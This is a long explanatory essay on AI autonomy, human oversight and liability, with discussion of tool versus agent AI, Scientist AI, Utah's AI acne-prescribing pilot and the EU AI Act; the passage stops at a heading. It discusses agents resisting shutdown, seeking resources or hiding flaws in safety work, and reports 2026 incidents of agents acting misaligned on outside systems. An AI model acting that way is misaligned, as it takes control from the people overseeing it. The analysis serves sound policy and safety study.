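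Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but does little by itself. Aguirre accepts very capable "Tool AI" as long as people can control it and it doesn't combine all three properties at a high level.

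He points out that this combination also makes human beings so effective, and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. If he is right, the machine that could do anyone's job is also the hardest to control. But his limit wouldn't save every job, because separate narrow systems could displace most radiologists, translators and drivers without any one system coming close to the combination he fears.

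### Why a capable agent might do things nobody asked for

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the danger. Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The paper starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Developers can't list everything they would find unacceptable, so any goal they set leaves gaps. Training may also give a system a somewhat different goal from the one they intended, which produces good behaviour in tests but not afterwards.

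Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no interruptions. A capable enough agent might therefore try to stop people from switching it off, even if it had no malice. A system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do this, and a weak agent would fail if it tried.

Aguirre goes further and calls superhuman AGI inherently uncontrollable, because people could neither understand nor predict it. But people can have some control over what they can't predict. Patients can't predict a surgeon's every movement, for example, but they still decide whether to have the operation. Bengio and colleagues argue more convincingly that agreements tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. A surgeon has to answer to courts and employers, but a superhuman agent might not need anything from people or have any reason to fear them.

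People could gradually lose influence even if none of this happened and every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for people to have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems. A law can grant the authority, but capacity is harder to guarantee because people also need enough time and knowledge to see that something is wrong.

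### Could AI be brilliant without having goals?

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to keep most of the benefits of very capable AI without building agents. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger they describe, so developers could make it more intelligent without creating that danger if they removed its goals and restricted its actions.

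Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have two parts. The first, the world model, would suggest theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. The second would use those theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, it would estimate the probability that the answer is true. For example, it might give a radiologist an 80% probability that a shadow on a scan is cancer. It wouldn't order a biopsy or keep any information about the patient for the next question.

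In theory, each properly posed question would have one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions. The system therefore could not choose its answers based on their effects.

Scientist AI could also recommend experiments. Bengio and colleagues would have it favour those with the highest expected information gain:

Information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the experiment

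Uncertainty here is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the competing theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which makes the uncertainty 1 bit. If an experiment would come out positive 90% of the time under theory A and 10% of the time under theory B, running it would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average. If those chances were 60% and 40%, it would remove only 0.03 bits on average. A system can do this calculation without wanting either theory to be true, and people can then decide whether to run the experiment.

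Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world, because people act on them. A forecast that one candidate will win an election could change who votes. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

They also consider whether a theory inside the system could contain a hidden agenda. They think this is unlikely because the system would favour short theories, and every extra 10 bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset. But they say this threat needs more research, and a real system would only approximate the correct probabilities.

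The most serious weakness is that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and carrying out its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that technical safeguards wouldn't be enough without laws and international agreements. So Scientist AI might prevent an accidental loss of control but couldn't stop people from deliberately building agents.

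### Tool AI against agent AI

The idea of keeping AI as an adviser is older than today's language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the institute, now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can ask for another. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car. He saw working out the best action as a separate step from carrying it out, so a programmer could easily leave out the second step and have the software display the result instead. He thought an AGI built this way would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

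The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title means only that users and competition push developers to turn tools into agents. According to Gwern, agents are more useful than tools and can also become more intelligent.

Machines that act on their own are said to be useful because people want results, as a driver wants to arrive and not just to have good directions. If a machine only gives advice, someone has to spend time reading it, deciding and acting. Suppose a piece of work takes an hour, with 54 minutes for the machine and six for a person to approve the result. Approval takes a tenth of the time, and that share grows as the machine gets faster, so the delay matters more.

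| Speed of the machine | Machine's time | Person's time | Total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 6 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 12 times |

At first the company gains little by removing the person, but once the machine is a hundred times faster, the person causes nearly all the delay. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it follows the same logic as the weak-link model. In Gwern's example of financial trading, a person who accounted for half the delay in each decision would keep the system from ever running more than twice as fast.

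Acting also gives a machine feedback. A program that only suggests a software repair may never get the result. An agent can make the repair, run the software and try another if the software still fails.

Agents can learn more efficiently too, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns from measurements at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand to get within about a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500, see whether the material melts, and rule out half the range. Repeating this gets it within a degree after ten measurements. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in the human games.

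Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only give advice. That may be true of an ideal agent's performance, but it doesn't show that an agent is as safe as a tool, because an agent that can stick to giving advice may not do so when it should.

In the argument about learning, Gwern also treats very different actions alike. Choosing which temperature to test next is much less dangerous than spending money or contacting strangers. Karnofsky had suggested that a tool could collect data in a fixed set of safe ways and recommend what other data people should collect. Scientist AI would similarly recommend experiments. Gwern shows that AI benefits from making choices, but not that it needs the freedom to take any action.

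Later events gave each of them some support. Language models got most of their general knowledge by predicting text, not by acting, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected. But a model that can predict what people write can also predict what a person pursuing a goal would do next, so developers found it fairly easy to turn predictors into agents. Karnofsky was right that a programmer could leave out the instruction to act, but that doesn't prevent other programmers from easily adding it.

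The AI's own advice might lead to the same result. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on this debate, observes that asking a tool for the best plan means asking it to make good use of every available resource. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let the AI do the work.

### What competition does to human approval

Whether a company keeps a person in the process depends on what her approval is worth to it. A simple rule is that approval pays if:

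*e* × *p* × *H* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the AI's action is wrong, *p* is the chance that the person catches a wrong action, *H* is the cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of approval, including the delay. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, the person catches half of those, each mistake costs $10,000 and each approval costs $20. Approval then saves an average of $50 per action, so it is worth paying for. If the AI improves until only one action in 1,000 is wrong, approval saves only $5 per action, and the company will stop paying for it.

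That may be sensible if the company pays for all its mistakes. But if other people bear nine tenths of the cost, approval saves the company only $5 even at the higher error rate. The company will then remove the person, even though society would be better off if she stayed. Aguirre's proposal of strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless, would narrow this gap for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. It couldn't close the gap for a catastrophe that cost more than any company could pay.

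Karnofsky anticipated the argument that people would race to build agents to gain power, and replied that developers reckless enough to do so would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the answer was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it implies that keeping AI as a tool takes more than good design. Bengio and colleagues also think that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can prevent this.

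In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic about competition. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a particular kind of task. A translation service, for example, could be superhuman and know a great deal about the world without having any plans for it. His talk slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), apply the same idea to AI research. Research is itself a set of tasks, so automating them could lead to very rapid progress without relying on a single agent that improves itself.

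In this picture, agents are one product among many. A system with a limited task may have no reason to seek power, since continuing to run after a page is finished does little to help a system translate it. Drexler also argues that competition gives people little incentive to let AI make strategic decisions, as opposed to carrying them out.

When strategic decisions are rare, the small delay from having people make them supports his view. A board that spends a week deciding whether to build a factory adds about 1% to a two-year project. But if machines could build the factory in two weeks, the board's week would be a third of the total time. The pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines could therefore grow as everything else speeds up.

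Drexler's picture also leaves out some of what customers want. Someone may want an agent that makes money by whatever means it can find, which a collection of limited services doesn't offer. Drexler himself warns that advanced services could make it easier to build dangerous agents. The leading companies have also built general models, which they sell both as advisers and as agents, instead of thousands of specialised systems. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are moving to agents because customers want them.

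### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models' behaviour was misaligned in four such cases, but found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

These incidents support the case for restraint in one respect. An agent can cause trouble by pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly, even if it has no hidden goals. A system that could only answer questions would have needed a person to act on its answers.

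Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed, so a company can't yet rely on such tests to determine how much freedom an agent can safely have. Anthropic also employed many skilled people, and that wasn't enough to prevent the incidents. But the incidents don't show that agents seek power or resist control, as Bengio and Aguirre fear much more capable ones might, or that better training can't solve the problem.

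### Can AI help make AI safe?

Many people in the industry think safety will come from aligning capable systems, not from limiting them. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. An aligned agent could act on its own for days without anyone having to approve each step.

Altman and Pachocki call alignment a hard research problem in its own right. They expect that within a few years AI's contribution to AI research will determine the pace of progress, and they believe their researchers will need AI to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. This is part of their case for building an automated AI researcher.

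Using AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy need not be circular, because the AI that helps can be less capable than the AI that researchers eventually want to align. A weaker system could help align a slightly stronger one, which could then help with the next. Researchers also don't have to trust the source of an idea if they can check the idea itself, just as a computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct no matter who wrote it.

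Much of alignment research is harder to check than a proof. Researchers want to know how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested, including some where mistakes could be disastrous. Small risks also add up. If each step from one generation of AI to the next has a 95% chance of going well, and the risks are independent, the chance that ten steps all go well is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%.

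Bengio and colleagues worry that an untrusted agent might propose a design that served its own goals and contained flaws people couldn't find. They would still use AI for this research, but they would choose Scientist AI because it has no goals. Karnofsky similarly suggested in 2012 that a tool AGI might help so much with safety that it would make earlier work on the problem irrelevant. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of AI should do the research. Bengio and colleagues face a milder version of the same circularity, since they would first have to establish that Scientist AI had no goals.

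The plan also depends on how much AI speeds up other research. Suppose that, at the present pace, superintelligence would take ten years and learning to align it would take twenty. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in one year and alignment in two, which is still too late. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as the research leading to superintelligence, or companies would have to hold back their most capable systems until alignment caught up. Altman and Pachocki want the world to be able to slow development when necessary, but building an automated researcher to speed up AI research in general doesn't by itself speed up alignment research more than the rest.

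They also want people to keep setting direction and applying judgement. That gives people control only if some of them understand the research well enough to reject it. Anthropic's hiring suggests that agents are taking over the junior work that usually gives people that understanding. Keeping beginners in this work could help keep AI under control, even when an agent would do their tasks better.

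## Who answers for the result when a machine does the job?

Even an AI that stays under control will make ordinary mistakes. Anyone harmed by a mistake will want an explanation and compensation, and may want somebody to blame. If a doctor did the work, the patient knows whom to ask. Supporters of augmentation often give this accountability as a reason to keep a person in the job, whether or not that person improves the results.

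### How a mistake can be nobody's fault

People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the facts that mattered and could have acted differently. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that older machines fitted this rule well, because users could read in a manual what to expect. In his example, a man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

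Machines that learn fit the rule less well. Nobody writes down what a neural network should do in each case, and its programmers can't look inside it for a list of what it has learned. They can only test it, so they can't tell users exactly what to expect. The users therefore don't have full control either. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

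Suppose a woman gets acne treatment through an online clinic's app. On the medical history form she writes that antibiotics once wrecked her gut. They had given her colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and people with that history shouldn't use clindamycin, even as a gel. The app's AI model disregards her remark and prescribes clindamycin gel, and she becomes seriously ill.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
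|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | That it would make some mistakes, but not this one | Tested it on more patients who describe illnesses in everyday words |
| Clinic that runs the app and employs the doctor | The test results, but not how the model would read this form | Allowed fewer drugs or paid for more checking |
| Supervising doctor | The danger of clindamycin after colitis, but perhaps not this patient's history | Refused the prescription, if she saw it in time |
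| Patient | Her history, but not why it mattered | Gone to a doctor in person |

There is a gap in responsibility only when all four took reasonable care and the patient still fell ill. If the developer never tested the model on everyday language, or the doctor read the form and missed the warning, this is ordinary carelessness.

Matthias probably makes the gap look wider than it is. He dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing how often a lift works well doesn't guarantee that it won't go wrong. But we blame drunk drivers even if they couldn't have known whom they would hit. A company that knows one prescription in 1,000 will be wrong has chosen to take that risk with other people's health. Matthias also worried especially about machines that keep learning after they are sold. But developers of medical AI usually stop training a model before they release it, so they can test the same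 model that patients will use.

Some of the gap in responsibility remains, though. A company that tested carefully and disclosed the risk may have done nothing wrong, even though the patient is still ill.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions that any autonomous system could meet or fail:

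- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person has to understand what the system can do, and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking failed in the acne case. The clinic had good reason not to give people antibiotics that would harm them, and the relevant fact was on the form, but that fact did not affect the prescription.

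Whether an outcome traces back to a person depends on what that person knew and could do. Suppose the clinic's medical director approved the list of drugs and the rules for passing patients on to a doctor. The outcome traces back to her if she knew how the model handled everyday language and had the power to switch it off, but not if she simply signed whatever documents the developer sent.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each prescription. An app could meet both without a doctor seeing the case if it stopped whenever a patient mentioned a bad reaction to antibiotics and the director responsible for it had tested that rule. A clinic where an exhausted doctor clicks "approve" all day could fail both. So this account gives only limited support to keeping doctors in the task for the sake of accountability. It requires someone who understands the system and can change it, and one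 person might do that for a million prescriptions.

The account is less clear about whose reasons should count when they conflict. A clinic wants its patients to be safe, but it also saves money each time the app doesn't call in a doctor.

### Can a person check every decision?

The usual answer to the responsibility gap is a human in the loop, someone who must approve the machine's decision or can stop it. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds is hardly enough to read a medical history and look at photographs. At five minutes each, the review would take 83 hours, a day's work for more than ten doctors.

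In 2004, Matthias discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He pointed out that if an expert were available to check every such machine, nobody would need the machine.

Companies can also save money by making the human check very short. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

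More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to disagree when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests people mostly can't. Green argues that such policies are worse than useless, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

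Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works, and get public approval before starting. The agency could still use a human reviewer where trials showed that one helped, but could not add one simply because the arrangement sounds responsible.

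### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent mistakes can still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by putting the blame on a person who had little control over what the technology did.

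Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so. Much of the news coverage focused on their errors.

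Responsibility was less clear-cut in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during computer-controlled driving, and had given her the job of watching a machine that hardly ever needed her, which people are bad at.

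In an earlier abstract, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* (University of Miami School of Law), Elish connects the problem to talk of augmentation, the common promise that robots will work alongside people instead of replacing them, with a human in the loop who can always overrule the machine. In practice, a worker can still take all of the blame after a machine has taken over most of the task. The supervising doctor in the acne case is in this position if her name is on a prescription she never saw.

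### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software for hiring and for deciding who gets credit, and many medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, reject or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

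Under Article 14, the amount of human oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

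Article 14 would help the supervising doctor more than just requiring her signature would, because it requires the developer to give her the means to intervene. But it sets no minimum time per case, and telling people about automation bias doesn't eliminate it.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing an arrangement in which human review starts strict and then loosens. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels for it. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their faces and fill in a medical history. The app then scores the acne's severity and refers serious cases to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

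The state has kept the risk low. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has a known reason not to take the drug. Patients can speak to a doctor for free at any hour.

| Stage | Who decides before the patient gets the drug | What doctors check | Does a person still do the task? |
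|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors, on the AI's recommendation | Every case, beforehand | Yes, if they form their own judgement |
| Up to about the 500th patient | The AI | Every case, afterwards | No |
| After that | The AI | A sample, afterwards | No |

Accounts differ on some details. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, not the first 500. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that doctors would check weekly samples in the last stage, but the state describes monthly samples of at least 10%.

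This is no longer augmentation from the 101st patient on, because the AI examines the patient and chooses the treatment, and a doctor finds out later. It could stop being augmentation sooner if the doctor approves everything without really looking, since that also hands the task over to the AI.

Utah may soon write a similar boundary into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill of 24 November with three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider's review, under an approved written protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", in which a provider evaluates the output for the particular patient before it reaches them. Nolla's first stage looks assistive and its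 second looks directive. In the last stage, most prescriptions can go out without a doctor ever looking at them, which is much closer to autonomous.

Other definitions of supervision are looser. The American Legislative Exchange Council's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators, treats an AI as supervised if it acts under a licensed provider who can still intervene. Under that wording, a company could argue that even Nolla's last stage is supervised.

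### Who is liable at each stage

On paper, responsibility hardly changes from one stage to the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that every prescription is issued under the name and licence of a human doctor. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must have insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money. The office's agreement with Nolla (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output.

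What changes is how much the named doctor can do. Suppose the clindamycin mistake happened in this pilot, because the app failed to recognise the patient's remark as a reason to refer her:

- If she were the 50th patient, two doctors would have a chance to stop the prescription. If they missed the warning, she could accuse them of ordinary negligence.
- If she were the 300th, a doctor might notice a few days after she started using the gel. The doctor couldn't have stopped the prescription, so a court would have to ask whether she was careless in approving the protocol or slow to review the case. The claim against the company would be more straightforward.
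- If she were the 5,000th, there might be only a one in ten chance that any doctor would look at the case unless someone reported a problem. The doctor's name would still be on the prescription.

No court has yet decided a case like this. Doctors already authorise some treatments for patients they never meet, for example when they sign a standing order that lets nurses give flu vaccinations. Holding the doctor responsible seems fair if the doctor wrote the order, understands it and can withdraw it. It would be much less fair to hold a doctor responsible for an AI's work if the doctor contributed little more than a licence number.

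The pilot also weakens one kind of accountability. Nolla's agreement preserves the right of patients and most public bodies to sue the company over physical harm, but this guarantee does not cover the division that licenses doctors. In an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), from Stanford University.

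The earlier pilot also shows how loosely people talk about augmentation. Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals* cites a principle of "doctor, not device" and promises to support human judgement, not replace it. Yet in the pilot's second phase, the AI can send a renewal straight to the pharmacist. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, thinks the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

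The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board, and officials told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

### Is the evidence good enough to loosen the checks?

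To move beyond prior approval, an AI in Utah's scheme has to agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have stopped. These tests are sensible, but the AI and the doctors can agree and both be wrong. If the doctors see the AI's recommendation first and approve it without much thought, the agreement rate goes up and the AI gets more freedom sooner. Using two doctors makes this less likely.

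Rare mistakes may also not show up among a few hundred patients. If the AI made a dangerous one in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is better evidence about rare mistakes if those cases resembled real patients.

The state's strongest safeguard is its rule for severe injuries. A company must report one within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every prescription until further notice. Regulators also get monthly reports and can end the agreement at any time. This is close to Green's institutional oversight, though the licensing board's complaint suggests that public scrutiny came late. The arrangement seems reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes will do little harm and some of the patients would otherwise have had no treatment. The same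 500 patients would be very weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe chemotherapy.

### Liability without a worker in the task

Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the colitis patient's treatment even if nobody was to blame. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The United States already does this for injuries from common childhood vaccines. A small tax on each dose pays for a fund, and people with a recognised injury can claim from it without proving that anyone was careless.

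The cost of compensation can be modest. If one acne prescription in 100,000 caused $100,000 of harm, compensation would average $1 per prescription. The company could insure against that, and an insurer that raised the premium after each mistake would give the company a reason to improve the model.

The European Union's revised directive on product liability counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively hard to prove, courts can presume it. The directive covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI.

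Holding the company responsible also answers part of Matthias's argument. No single employee can predict the model's next mistake, but the company can see the results of every prescription and estimate how many will go wrong. It chooses which drugs to allow and can withdraw the app. Because it knows more and has more control than the doctor whose name is on the prescription, it is fairer to hold the company responsible.

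These arrangements can fail. A start-up that sets aside its own money instead of buying insurance may go bankrupt after a few serious injuries. Payment doesn't give the patient an explanation, and a rich company might treat compensation as a running cost. Lawmakers can address many of these problems by requiring insurance, records of each decision and a named executive who has to explain what happened. None of these measures requires a doctor to approve each case, so the need for compensation is a weak argument for keeping people in the task.

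### Gaps that people might welcome

Danaher, who would welcome the end of paid work, also questions whether we should always want to close the responsibility gap. In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients can make a defensible choice and still feel guilty for years. Danaher argues that being responsible for such choices is a burden, and that handing some of them to a machine could spare people from it. He therefore welcomes some responsibility gaps, but not all.

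His argument doesn't cover the acne case, where there was a right answer and the app got it wrong. Even in the ventilator case, people decided how many to buy and what rule the machine should follow. A hospital that blamed the algorithm for the death could avoid awkward questions about both decisions. The doctor on duty might welcome the gap in responsibility, but it could still be bad for the public unless somebody has to answer for the rule.

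### Decisions that people may owe each other

One argument for keeping people in the task is that they owe it to each other to make some decisions themselves, even if machines would be more accurate and every victim would be compensated. When a court sends someone to prison, it condemns her as well as protecting the public. Even if a machine would give more consistent sentences, she can reasonably want that judgement to come from someone who knows what losing one's freedom means, who can listen to her and show mercy, and who has to live with having made it.

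A defendant could also reasonably prefer a machine judge. Human judges differ in how harshly they punish similar crimes, and an innocent defendant may care much more about getting the right verdict than about who delivers it. As a compromise, machines could help examine the evidence while a person decides the punishment. How much accuracy to give up for a human judgement is a question of values, and defendants might answer it differently from the public.

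With some exceptions, EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a loan officer's signature at the end doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one.

The claim is most convincing for punishing people, taking children away from their parents and perhaps killing in war. It is weak for prescribing acne cream, and most jobs consist mainly of tasks more like that than like sentencing. Where the claim does apply, it requires much more than a human in the loop. A judge, for example, needs time to hear the case and real freedom to reject the machine's recommendation, and someone has to pay for enough judges to make that possible.

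## Can society choose, or is full automation coming anyway?

Society can keep human judges, or any other human workers, only if people can decide how far automation goes. Barnett and colleagues think people can't. They argue that somebody will build AI agents that take over whole jobs whatever anyone else prefers, so the choice between those agents and tools that help workers is a false one. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

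Their argument has five premises:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and several people often make the same one independently.
2. Civilisations that had no contact with each other developed the same basic technologies.
3. Societies can't permanently give up a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
4. Machines that do a whole job will outcompete tools that help a person do it.
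5. A country that refuses such machines will fall far behind the rest of the world.

### What the history of invention shows

The evidence for simultaneous invention is good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the patent office on the same day. As a recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

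So no single inventor can hold back an idea for long, and if Mechanize closed tomorrow, other companies would carry on. But simultaneous invention doesn't show which of several workable designs will attract money. In the 1950s, engineers knew several ways to build a nuclear reactor, and the US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this head start explains why these reactors came to dominate power stations, although another design might have been better.

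AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them could be alternative technologies, in which case funding could favour either. Or AI that helps workers could be an early stage of AI that replaces them, so that choosing it only delays replacement. Barnett and his co-founders believe it is an early stage. They expect AI to augment people for now because its abilities are still limited.

To support their second premise, they point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much like Spain. But societies look most alike when described in broad terms. They also list the wheel as an independent invention. Ancient Mexicans made small wheeled figures, but archaeologists have found no sign that they used carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The Incas ran an empire of millions without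 a conventional script, keeping records on knotted cords. An idea can go unused for centuries if the economy gives people little reason to use it.

Those civilisations also couldn't have made an agreement about technology, because they didn't know about each other. So we can learn little from their history about what governments could do if they negotiated.

### Has anyone given up a useful technology?

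Nuclear power and human cloning are the usual counterexamples. Barnett and colleagues argue that the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

Both answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. It began as the idea that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, and now covers only technologies with a quick, overwhelming advantage and no substitute. Few technologies fit that description. And if every technology that people restrict is explained afterward as too slow or too easy to replace, no example could ever count against the theory. Choices also matter a good deal where substitutes exist. For example, France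 gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

Governments failed to stop nuclear weapons from existing, but they limited their spread, even though governments wanted them badly and nothing else was as powerful. That makes them the hardest test of whether a technology's use can be limited. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Similarly, even if machines inevitably become able to do every job, many countries might still restrict which jobs they do.

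Their other examples are Catholic rulers' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on encryption software in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In each case people could smuggle or copy what the government wanted to control. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide. But a finished model is software, so anyone who obtains it can copy it as easily as an encryption program.

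The fourth premise rests on the example of cleaning rooms, where robots can work without a person in each room. The same reasoning applies to other jobs where customers care only about the result. It applies less well to footballers or priests, because people may also care who does the work. In medicine and law, the government decides who may do the work. Competition may push companies to replace people wherever this is allowed and saves money, but governments can still limit where it is allowed.

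### Delay, and the race between countries

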